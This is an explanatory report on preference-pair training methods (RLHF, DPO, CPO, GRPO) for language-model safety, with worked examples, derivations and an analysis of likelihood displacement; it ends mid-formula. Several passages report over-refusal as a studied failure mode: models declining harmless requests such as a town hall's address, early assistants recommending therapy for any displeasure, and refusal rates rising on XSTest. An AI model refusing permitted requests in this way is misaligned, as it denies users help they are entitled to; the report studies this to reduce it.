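# Contrastive preference optimisation for safety alignment

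## What preference pairs are and why safety training uses them

Contrastive preference optimisation is a family of methods for adjusting how a language model behaves after its main training on text. The methods use preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one. Developers use such pairs to train models in writing style and instruction following as well as safety. In safety training, a model learns from the pairs which requests to refuse, which to answer, and how to do either well.

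Take a user who names a private person and asks for her home address. A model might respond in any of these ways:

- **Response A** gives the address: "She lives at [street address]."
- **Response B** refuses flatly: "I can't help with that."
- **Response C** declines and offers a lawful way to make contact: "I can't share a private person's address. If you need to reach her, you could ask a mutual friend to pass on a message, or write to her through her employer."

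Most people would rank C first and A last. The training method has to turn that ranking into a change in probabilities.

### Response probability and the limits of imitation

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

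$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The product shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion, so in practice one adds logarithms instead (the sum here is about −22.3). Response C is longer than B and has many near-paraphrases, so any exact wording of C will usually have a far lower probability than B, even in a model that nearly always declines in C's manner. Raw probabilities are therefore not very informative by themselves. The change in a response's probability since some starting point is more informative. To measure it, one keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model.

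Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these probabilities. It shows the model a prompt with a good response and minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, usually counting only the response's tokens. If the data contain C, SFT raises the probability of C, token by token. Because probabilities sum to one, this also pushes down the alternative tokens at each position. The push is proportional to each token's current probability, whether the token would begin a street address or another polite refusal, because nothing in the data marks A as a response to avoid.

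Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this limit in machine translation. They used two automatic evaluators to compare human reference translations with the output of their own SFT-trained model. For translation into English, the model's output scored higher than the human reference in 73% of cases on one evaluator and 60% on the other, though for translation out of English the human references mostly scored higher. A model that imitates flawed references learns their flaws. Xu and colleagues add that fine-tuning on better translations would still not teach a model to reject nearly correct ones. Their measurements support only the point about flawed references. The point about rejection rests on the form of the SFT loss, but it is a good argument and applies equally to refusals.

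### What each pair teaches

A preference pair supplies the missing label, but only for the contrast between its two responses, so what the model learns depends on which responses are in the pair. Suppose that of 100 samples from a model, 60 resemble A, 30 resemble B and 10 resemble C. The table gives invented but possible results of training on each pair, assuming for simplicity that the response outside the pair keeps its share.

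| Training pair | A: gives address | B: flat refusal | C: declines and helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B preferred to A | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| C preferred to A | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| C preferred to B | 60 | 5 | 35 |

Training a model to prefer B to A stops most disclosures but makes the model curt. The pair also doesn't show why B is preferred. A model could fit it by learning to protect private people, or by learning to decline any request containing the word "address". In the second case, it will refuse to give the address of the town hall. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

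With C preferred to A, the model learns to withhold the address and offer something in its place, but the pair contains no evidence that C is better than B. With C preferred to B, the model learns how to decline. Both of those responses are safe, so a model can fit the pair perfectly and still give out addresses as often as before. The loss on a pair has no term for a response outside it, but training on the pair can still affect other responses because they share tokens and depend on the same model parameters. For example, raising the probability of C's opening words, "I can't", also makes B more likely.

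### From penalised tokens to direct preference training

Training against bad outputs is older than chat assistants. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop language models repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They kept the ordinary imitation loss and added a penalty, $-\log(1 - p)$, on the probability $p$ of each unwanted token, mostly using tokens that had already occurred. The penalty shrinks as $p$ falls. They also cite an early safety use, in which He and Glass used negative training to prevent malicious responses in dialogue. But unlikelihood training treats a token as bad in itself and does not compare two whole responses, which is necessary to judge whether C is better than B.

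Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Developers usually sample two responses to each prompt from an SFT model, and people choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one over the other. Under the standard formula, a gap of 1 means people would choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty discourages drift from the starting model. Some safety pipelines use a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness.

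Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied this procedure to safety in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and their data became a standard resource. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* response, which served as the dispreferred one. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

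The two sets conflicted, so a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other, which means it systematically chose the wrong response. One would expect this from the address request, where judging only by helpfulness favours A and judging only by harmlessness favours B. Training reward models on a mixture largely fixed the problem, and worked best for large models. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on the harmlessness loss tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion).

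The trained assistants also showed this tension. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues blame this partly on how easy refusal is, because a model can score well on hostile prompts by doing little more than recognising them and replying "I can't answer that". They also blame their own data collection. Workers always steered the conversation towards the worse response, so the later turns of a dialogue never showed a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. They wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". In the address example, data like theirs would teach the model to avoid A but give it little reason to prefer C to B. They eased the problem by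 using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have workers pick the best response instead. The harmlessness comparisons did have their intended effect. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, models trained on both sets were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness data alone.

RLHF is laborious because it involves several models and repeated sampling. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for an SFT run and 60 for the PPO run, though neither figure is a full total. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is simpler. It trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons with a classification-like loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each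 update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one, and the update is largest for pairs that the model orders wrongly, as measured against the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without that weighting. They also tested a whole-response version of unlikelihood training as a baseline, and on film reviews DPO achieved higher reward than this baseline for the same drift from the reference model.

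*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* also tests DPO on Anthropic's comparisons, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Among the methods that need little compute, only DPO produced responses that beat the dataset's own preferred responses. It did about as well as drawing 128 samples and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The result is limited evidence about safety, because the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, rated helpfulness and the experiment did not measure harm separately.

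The same experiment departed from DPO as first described, which takes both responses from the SFT model that is about to undergo preference training. Such responses are on-policy data, while responses from people or other models are off-policy, so a developer who reuses a public dataset is working off-policy. The Anthropic responses came from a different and much larger model, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred ones, which made it more likely to generate similar responses. Even on-policy pairs become less on-policy during a long run, because training changes the policy from the model that wrote them.

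### Names that sound alike

The literature uses nearly the same name for several things. "Contrastive Preference Optimization" (CPO) is a loss that Xu and colleagues devised for translation. It resembles DPO but drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the preferred response. "Contrastive Preference Learning" is a method from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) that learns from sequences of actions, which they tested on robot manipulation tasks. They assume that people compare behaviours by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best available course, and not by total reward. In this report, lower-case "contrastive preference optimisation" means the whole family of losses that train a policy directly on pairs, including DPO and CPO.

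### Preference pairs in recent pipelines

Developers now often combine preference training with other stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a research paper on detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern recipe, with DPO typically after SFT. Developers' own technical reports differ on the details. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili that went through SFT and then DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, with no reinforcement learning. The newest models in its comparisons date from 2024, so the recipe may be older than the report. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a short DPO run comes after a long stage of distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one, and before several reinforcement learning runs. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) uses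 established algorithms for SFT, and its new work is in the reinforcement learning that follows. These three reports are too few to show what is usual, and none comes from a developer of the leading models.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as widely used for safety. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. It is also contrastive in a sense, but it can only compare responses that the model itself samples. If each sample is safe with probability $p$, a group of $G$ contains both safe and unsafe responses with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For a prompt on which the model is safe 1% of the time, a group of eight is mixed in only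 about 8% of cases. In the rest, all eight responses almost always score the same, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups in a preliminary run were entirely unsafe.

Their remedy includes training on a safe reference response for each harmful prompt. A preference pair can do similar work, because its preferred response may come from outside the model's usual behaviour: C can enter the data even if the model would almost never write it. How well DPO would do against GRPO here remains open, since Chen and colleagues did not include a DPO run in their main comparison. Nor did plain GRPO come free of side effects. On one model with 8 billion parameters it cut harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 52% to 19%, while refusals on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal, rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. (These are baseline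 figures from a paper that proposes a rival method.)

Using safe responses from outside the model can cause its own problems. Li and colleagues first tried human-written refusals as the preferred responses and the SFT model's own answers as the dispreferred ones. The human refusals were very improbable under the SFT model, and they report that training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose knowledge. They then used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make the SFT model generate the refusals itself. Training on these did not cause the same damage, and the preferred response was both safe and close to the model's usual output. They give no figures for either scheme, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

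## The direct preference loss, worked through step by step

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the two training stages of RLHF. They combined the formula used to train a reward model with the objective that the reinforcement learning stage maximises, which let them eliminate the reward model. The derivation needs only logarithms and some algebra, but it relies on several assumptions that safety data can violate.

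### From choices to rewards

Suppose each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for how good people find it. Write $y^+$ for the preferred response in a pair and $y^-$ for the dispreferred one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person chooses $y^+$:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

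The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the example of the private address, let A (gives the address) have reward 0, B (refuses flatly) reward 1 and C (declines and helps) reward 2. People then choose C over B about 73% of the time and C over A about 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 50 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. The derivation uses this fact later.

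### Maximising reward with a penalty on drift

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ is the price of drift. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response had the highest reward.

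This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting these definitions into the objective turns it into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

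The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each of its probabilities is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with reward. The table applies the formula to the address example, with the same starting shares as before.

| | A: gives address | B: flat refusal | C: declines and helps |
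|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A smaller $\beta$ reduces the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the optimum follows the rewards more closely. At $\beta = 1$, B remains more common than C even though C has the higher reward, because the reference model generates B three times as often.

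With three possible responses, $Z(x)$ is easy to compute. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by sampling responses and updating the model gradually.

### The inversion that removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

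$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference it cancels:

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

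The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the model in training in its place. Call that policy $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for all its parameters. Each term on the right then becomes an implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability:

$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one:

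$$m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(y^+) - \hat r_\theta(y^-)$$

The policy now doubles as a predictor of human choices, which assigns probability $\sigma(m_\theta)$ to the choice that the person made. Maximising the probability of all the recorded choices means minimising the average, over the dataset, of

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma(m_\theta)$$

For each pair, the DPO loss uses four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference values never change, so a developer can compute them once before training.

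### What each update does

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(-m_\theta)}_{\text{weight}} \Big[ \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}_{\text{push up}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}_{\text{push down}} \Big]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity increases fastest. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. On its own, the "push up" term would raise the log-probability of the preferred response, just as SFT does, and the "push down" term would lower the log-probability of the dispreferred response.

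Both pushes are scaled by the same weight, $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is the probability the policy implies that the rejected response would be preferred. The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so a pair that the policy has learned well has little further effect. The reference model is frozen and influences the update only through this weight.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, even if the model strongly favours the dispreferred response. The weight therefore depends on how the policy has changed since training began, not on how badly the original model ranked the pair.

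When two responses begin with the same words, the log-probability terms for those words are identical and also cancel exactly. B and C both open with "I can't", so when C is preferred to B, the loss acts directly only on the words that follow. It does not directly raise the probability of starting a refusal.

### One pair in numbers

Take a pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and reference log-probabilities of −20 for the preferred response and −15 for the dispreferred one. At the start the policy has the same values, so the margin is 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that later the policy gives −22 and −35. The margin is then

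$$0.1 \times (-22 + 20) - 0.1 \times (-35 + 15) = -0.2 + 2.0 = 1.8$$

The loss has dropped to about 0.153 and the weight to about 0.14. Yet the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 2, so that response is about 7.4 times less likely than before training. The loss improved because the log-probability of the dispreferred response fell much further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

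Very different policies reach the same loss:

| Policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, dispreferred | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −20 | −15 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later, as above | −22 | −35 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| Only the preferred response moves | −2 | −15 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| Both fall much further | −40 | −53 | 1.8 | 0.153 |

The loss constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, so both responses can lose probability. Other responses must then gain it, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. The probability could go to a better-worded refusal or to a fuller version of the street address.

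*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low loss does constrain contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the policy shifts the odds between two responses towards the one that people prefer, compared with the reference model. If the expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable value, this accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its own best value, so a loss within 0.02 of the optimum puts accuracy within 20 percentage points of its best. The result concerns the whole distribution of comparisons, so a low loss on the training pairs alone doesn't establish it. Wills and colleagues also point out that a policy can score well on this measure while both responses lose probability.

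A positive margin also does not mean that the policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred response. The reference model in the example made the dispreferred response about 148 times as likely as the preferred one, a difference of 5 in log-probability. To reverse that order, the margin has to exceed 0.5, which means the loss has to fall below 0.474. As the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. If the difference in log-probability had been 30, the loss would have had to fall below 0.049. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general result and concludes that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be very hard for DPO to reverse.

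The shrinking weight also affects which data are useful. By the end of the example, the pair's gradient has 28% of its initial weight, and at a margin of 4 it would have less than 4%. If an obvious feature marks the dispreferred response, a pair can reach that margin within a few updates. Pairs the policy already separates well then contribute little gradient, however many the dataset contains.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, regard the shrinking weight as a flaw for safety training, where a developer wants refusals to keep getting more reliable. They argue that DPO stops raising the probability of the safe response once it has moved slightly ahead of the harmful one. How soon this happens depends on $\beta$. When the log-ratio between the two responses has moved by 10 in favour of the safe one, the weight is 0.27 at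 $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.007 at $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used in their experiments. Their criticism is therefore much stronger at $\beta = 0.5$ than at 0.1.

### What beta controls

In the original objective, $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the loss, it sets how far the policy has to move to express a preference of a given strength. Wills and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the human preference. If people choose $y^+$ 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the best margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. To produce that margin, the log-ratio between the two responses must move by 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model and keeps the weight high for longer.

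Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Because $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, changing it can alter the speed of training, although optimisers that rescale gradients offset much of this effect. $\beta$ sets no upper limit on how far the policy can drift, and how well it restrains the policy depends on the labels.

### What the derivation assumes about preferences

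The derivation treats each label as a random draw. If people prefer $y^+$ 90% of the time, one label in ten should go the other way, and those contrary labels stop the margin from growing past 2.2. But a dataset often contains only one label for each pair, which implies a preference of 100% and infinite log-odds. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the KL penalty no longer fixes a stopping point. This problem is especially likely with safety data, because almost everyone would prefer C to A. In such cases, the shrinking weight and the developer's decision to stop training limit how far the policy moves.

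This criticism comes from Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument that DPO, by removing the separately trained reward model, also removes an important source of regularisation and may end in a policy that gives nearly all its probability to one response.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons lost accuracy on tests of common sense and mathematics, while models trained with the paper's own method, which adds an explicit penalty on drift, did not. The paper attributes the drop to a failure of KL regularisation. But models trained with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss that Azar and colleagues designed to give the margin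 a finite target, lost accuracy too, so overconfident labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that one score per response can account for every choice. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues note that DPO dispenses with the reward model but keeps this assumption. If people choose C over B 73% of the time and B over A 73% of the time, both log-odds are 1, so under Bradley-Terry the log-odds of C over A must be 2, or 88%. If people actually choose C over A 99% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. Cycles, in which people prefer C to B, B to A and A to C, fit even worse. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model doesn't remove this error. DPO can only fit a compromise between the margins, which depends on how often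 each comparison occurs in the data.

### What it assumes about the models

The reference model must give every response some probability, or the log-ratios would be undefined, and a language model's output layer ensures this in principle. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the pairs come from the reference model. The algebra still works for pairs from elsewhere, but those pairs may provide little evidence about the model's usual answers, because training on them may adjust the odds between two texts that the model would almost never write.

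Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the derivation hides a further condition: the optimal policy must itself make the preferred response more likely than the dispreferred one. The closed form implies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

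In the worked pair, the reference term is −5. If the difference in reward is 1, the optimum favours the preferred response at $\beta = 0.1$ (−5 + 10 = 5) but the dispreferred one at $\beta = 0.5$ (−5 + 2 = −3). Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in the second case. That seems too strong, because the inversion doesn't use their condition. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the policy can represent the optimum, the DPO loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, which still favours the dispreferred response. Their condition is better read as a warning that, under both methods, a reference model's strong preference for bad responses can persist even at the optimum.

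They add that as the gradient weakens, the policy can get stuck before it reverses the order of the two responses. In the worked pair at $\beta = 0.1$, the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38 by the time the policy makes the two responses equally likely, so it would get stuck only with a much larger $\beta$ or a much more biased reference model.

A more serious gap is that the closed form assumes the policy can represent any distribution over responses. In a real model, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so they cannot move independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy worse as a result, even with unlimited data that follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

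The example has three responses and a policy with a single parameter. Using the labels from the address example, raising the parameter multiplies B's probability relative to A by some factor and divides C's by the same factor. The three responses start out equally likely, and nearly all the pairs compare B with A. DPO raises the parameter to fit those pairs, which also lowers the probability of C, the best response. With $\beta = 2$ and the rewards used above, B ends at about 51%, A at 31% and C at 19%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.88. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would have lowered the parameter.

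The example from Gopalan and colleagues shows that the mix of comparisons in a dataset can determine which response gains probability, even when every label is right. It doesn't show how often this failure occurs in large models, because they built the example to fail and analysed only small departures from the reference model.

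## When training makes the preferred response less likely too

The worked example above showed likelihood displacement in a single pair. For a whole training run, Razin and colleagues define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Other researchers had noticed the pattern earlier, but Razin and colleagues gave the first systematic account of its causes and of where the lost probability goes.

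Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer C (declines and helps) to B (refuses flatly), and the exact wording of C becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability moves to paraphrases of C, because the model still declines and helps. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to responses substantially worse than C, such as A (gives the address). The log-probability of C may fall by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who tracks only that number can't tell which has happened. Benign displacement is probably common, because DPO has often improved general instruction following. But in mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement favours a wrong one.

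### One prompt and one-token answers

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage before DPO. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers, each time with a different prompt, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

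The preferred token lost probability at some point during training with every pair and every model. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but most of the lost probability went to lower-case versions of "yes". The result was worse when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and after five steps "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped SFT, so SFT isn't necessary for it.

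These percentages give the largest fall between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 65% to 44% at one point, but by step 100 it was 84 points above its starting value. The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 90 points, and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained the most. The most striking catastrophic case therefore ended up benign, but ordinary preference training often passes over each pair only once and could stop before such a reversal.

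### How "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden state, $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. To favour $y^+$ over $y^-$, training moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points the same way.

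Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the log-probability of the preferred token changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

$$W_{y^+} \cdot W_{y^-} \;+ \sum_{z \neq y^+,\, y^-} \pi(z \mid x)\; W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

The first term measures how similar the two unembeddings are. The sum measures how strongly the other tokens' unembeddings align with the update, weighted by each token's probability. This alignment, $W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$, also determines which of the other tokens gains most.

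An example with three tokens and invented unembeddings shows the effect. Let "No" be $(-1, 2)$, "Never" $(-2, 2)$ and "Yes" $(2, 0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves $(1, 0)$, because their second coordinates are equal. Moving the hidden state in that direction takes it away from "Never", but also towards "Yes".

| Hidden state | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (dispreferred) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
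| (0, 1), at the start | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| (0.25, 1) | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| (0.5, 1) | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| (1, 1), at the end | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" rises steadily from 0 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. The probability of "No" rises a little at first, but it keeps rising only while the token's first coordinate, −1, is above the probability-weighted average for all three tokens. That average starts at about −1.28 and rises as "Yes" becomes more likely.

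The example holds the unembeddings fixed, but real training changes them too. If the hidden state stayed at $(0, 1)$ and only the unembeddings moved, the same log-ratio of 1 would leave "No" at 69%, "Never" at 25% and "Yes" at 6%. The displacement in the example comes entirely from the hidden state moving.

The same problem can arise with real unembeddings. Razin and colleagues split $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ into a part parallel to the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and answers that they checked. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, so the update barely pointed towards "No".

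### From tokens to whole responses

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition that covers responses of any length. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\,\big(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

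where $C$ is positive and depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the weight on the pair. The change in each response depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred response loses probability whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$.

Suppose $g^+$ has a squared length of 4, $g^-$ has a squared length of 9, and their inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the preferred response changes by −1 and the dispreferred one by −4, so the loss improves while both fall. If the squared lengths are swapped, the changes are +4 and +1, so the loss still improves but a harmful dispreferred response becomes more likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO on summaries, they found that the dispreferred gradient was often the longer one, which makes both responses less likely.

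Shared wording makes the inner product large. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, older model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer gained probability. When each answer also contained the word "sentiment", the preferred answer lost probability, and it lost more when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement". Training raises the probability of this ending after one word and lowers it after the other, in nearly identical contexts. In their analysis, the word that differs gains probability but the identical words after it lose probability, so a long shared ending can outweigh the gain. Pal and colleagues had earlier linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning few changes turn one response into the other.

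Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred response becomes more likely when the answers are bare single words, while Razin and colleagues found cases where it becomes less likely with single tokens. These results are compatible because the proof assumes a frozen hidden state, which rules out the mechanism in the three-token example. If the hidden state can change, the result depends on the unembeddings of the particular words.

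Outside such controlled pairs, edit distance is a poor predictor of whether training will make the preferred response less likely. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by edit distance and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred responses became more likely in nearly every group. This is unsurprising, since two independently written answers rarely share a long ending.

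Their own measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, worked much better. To compute it, one runs the model over each response and adds up the hidden states at every token position. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two sums, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = s^+ \cdot s^- - \|s^+\|^2$$

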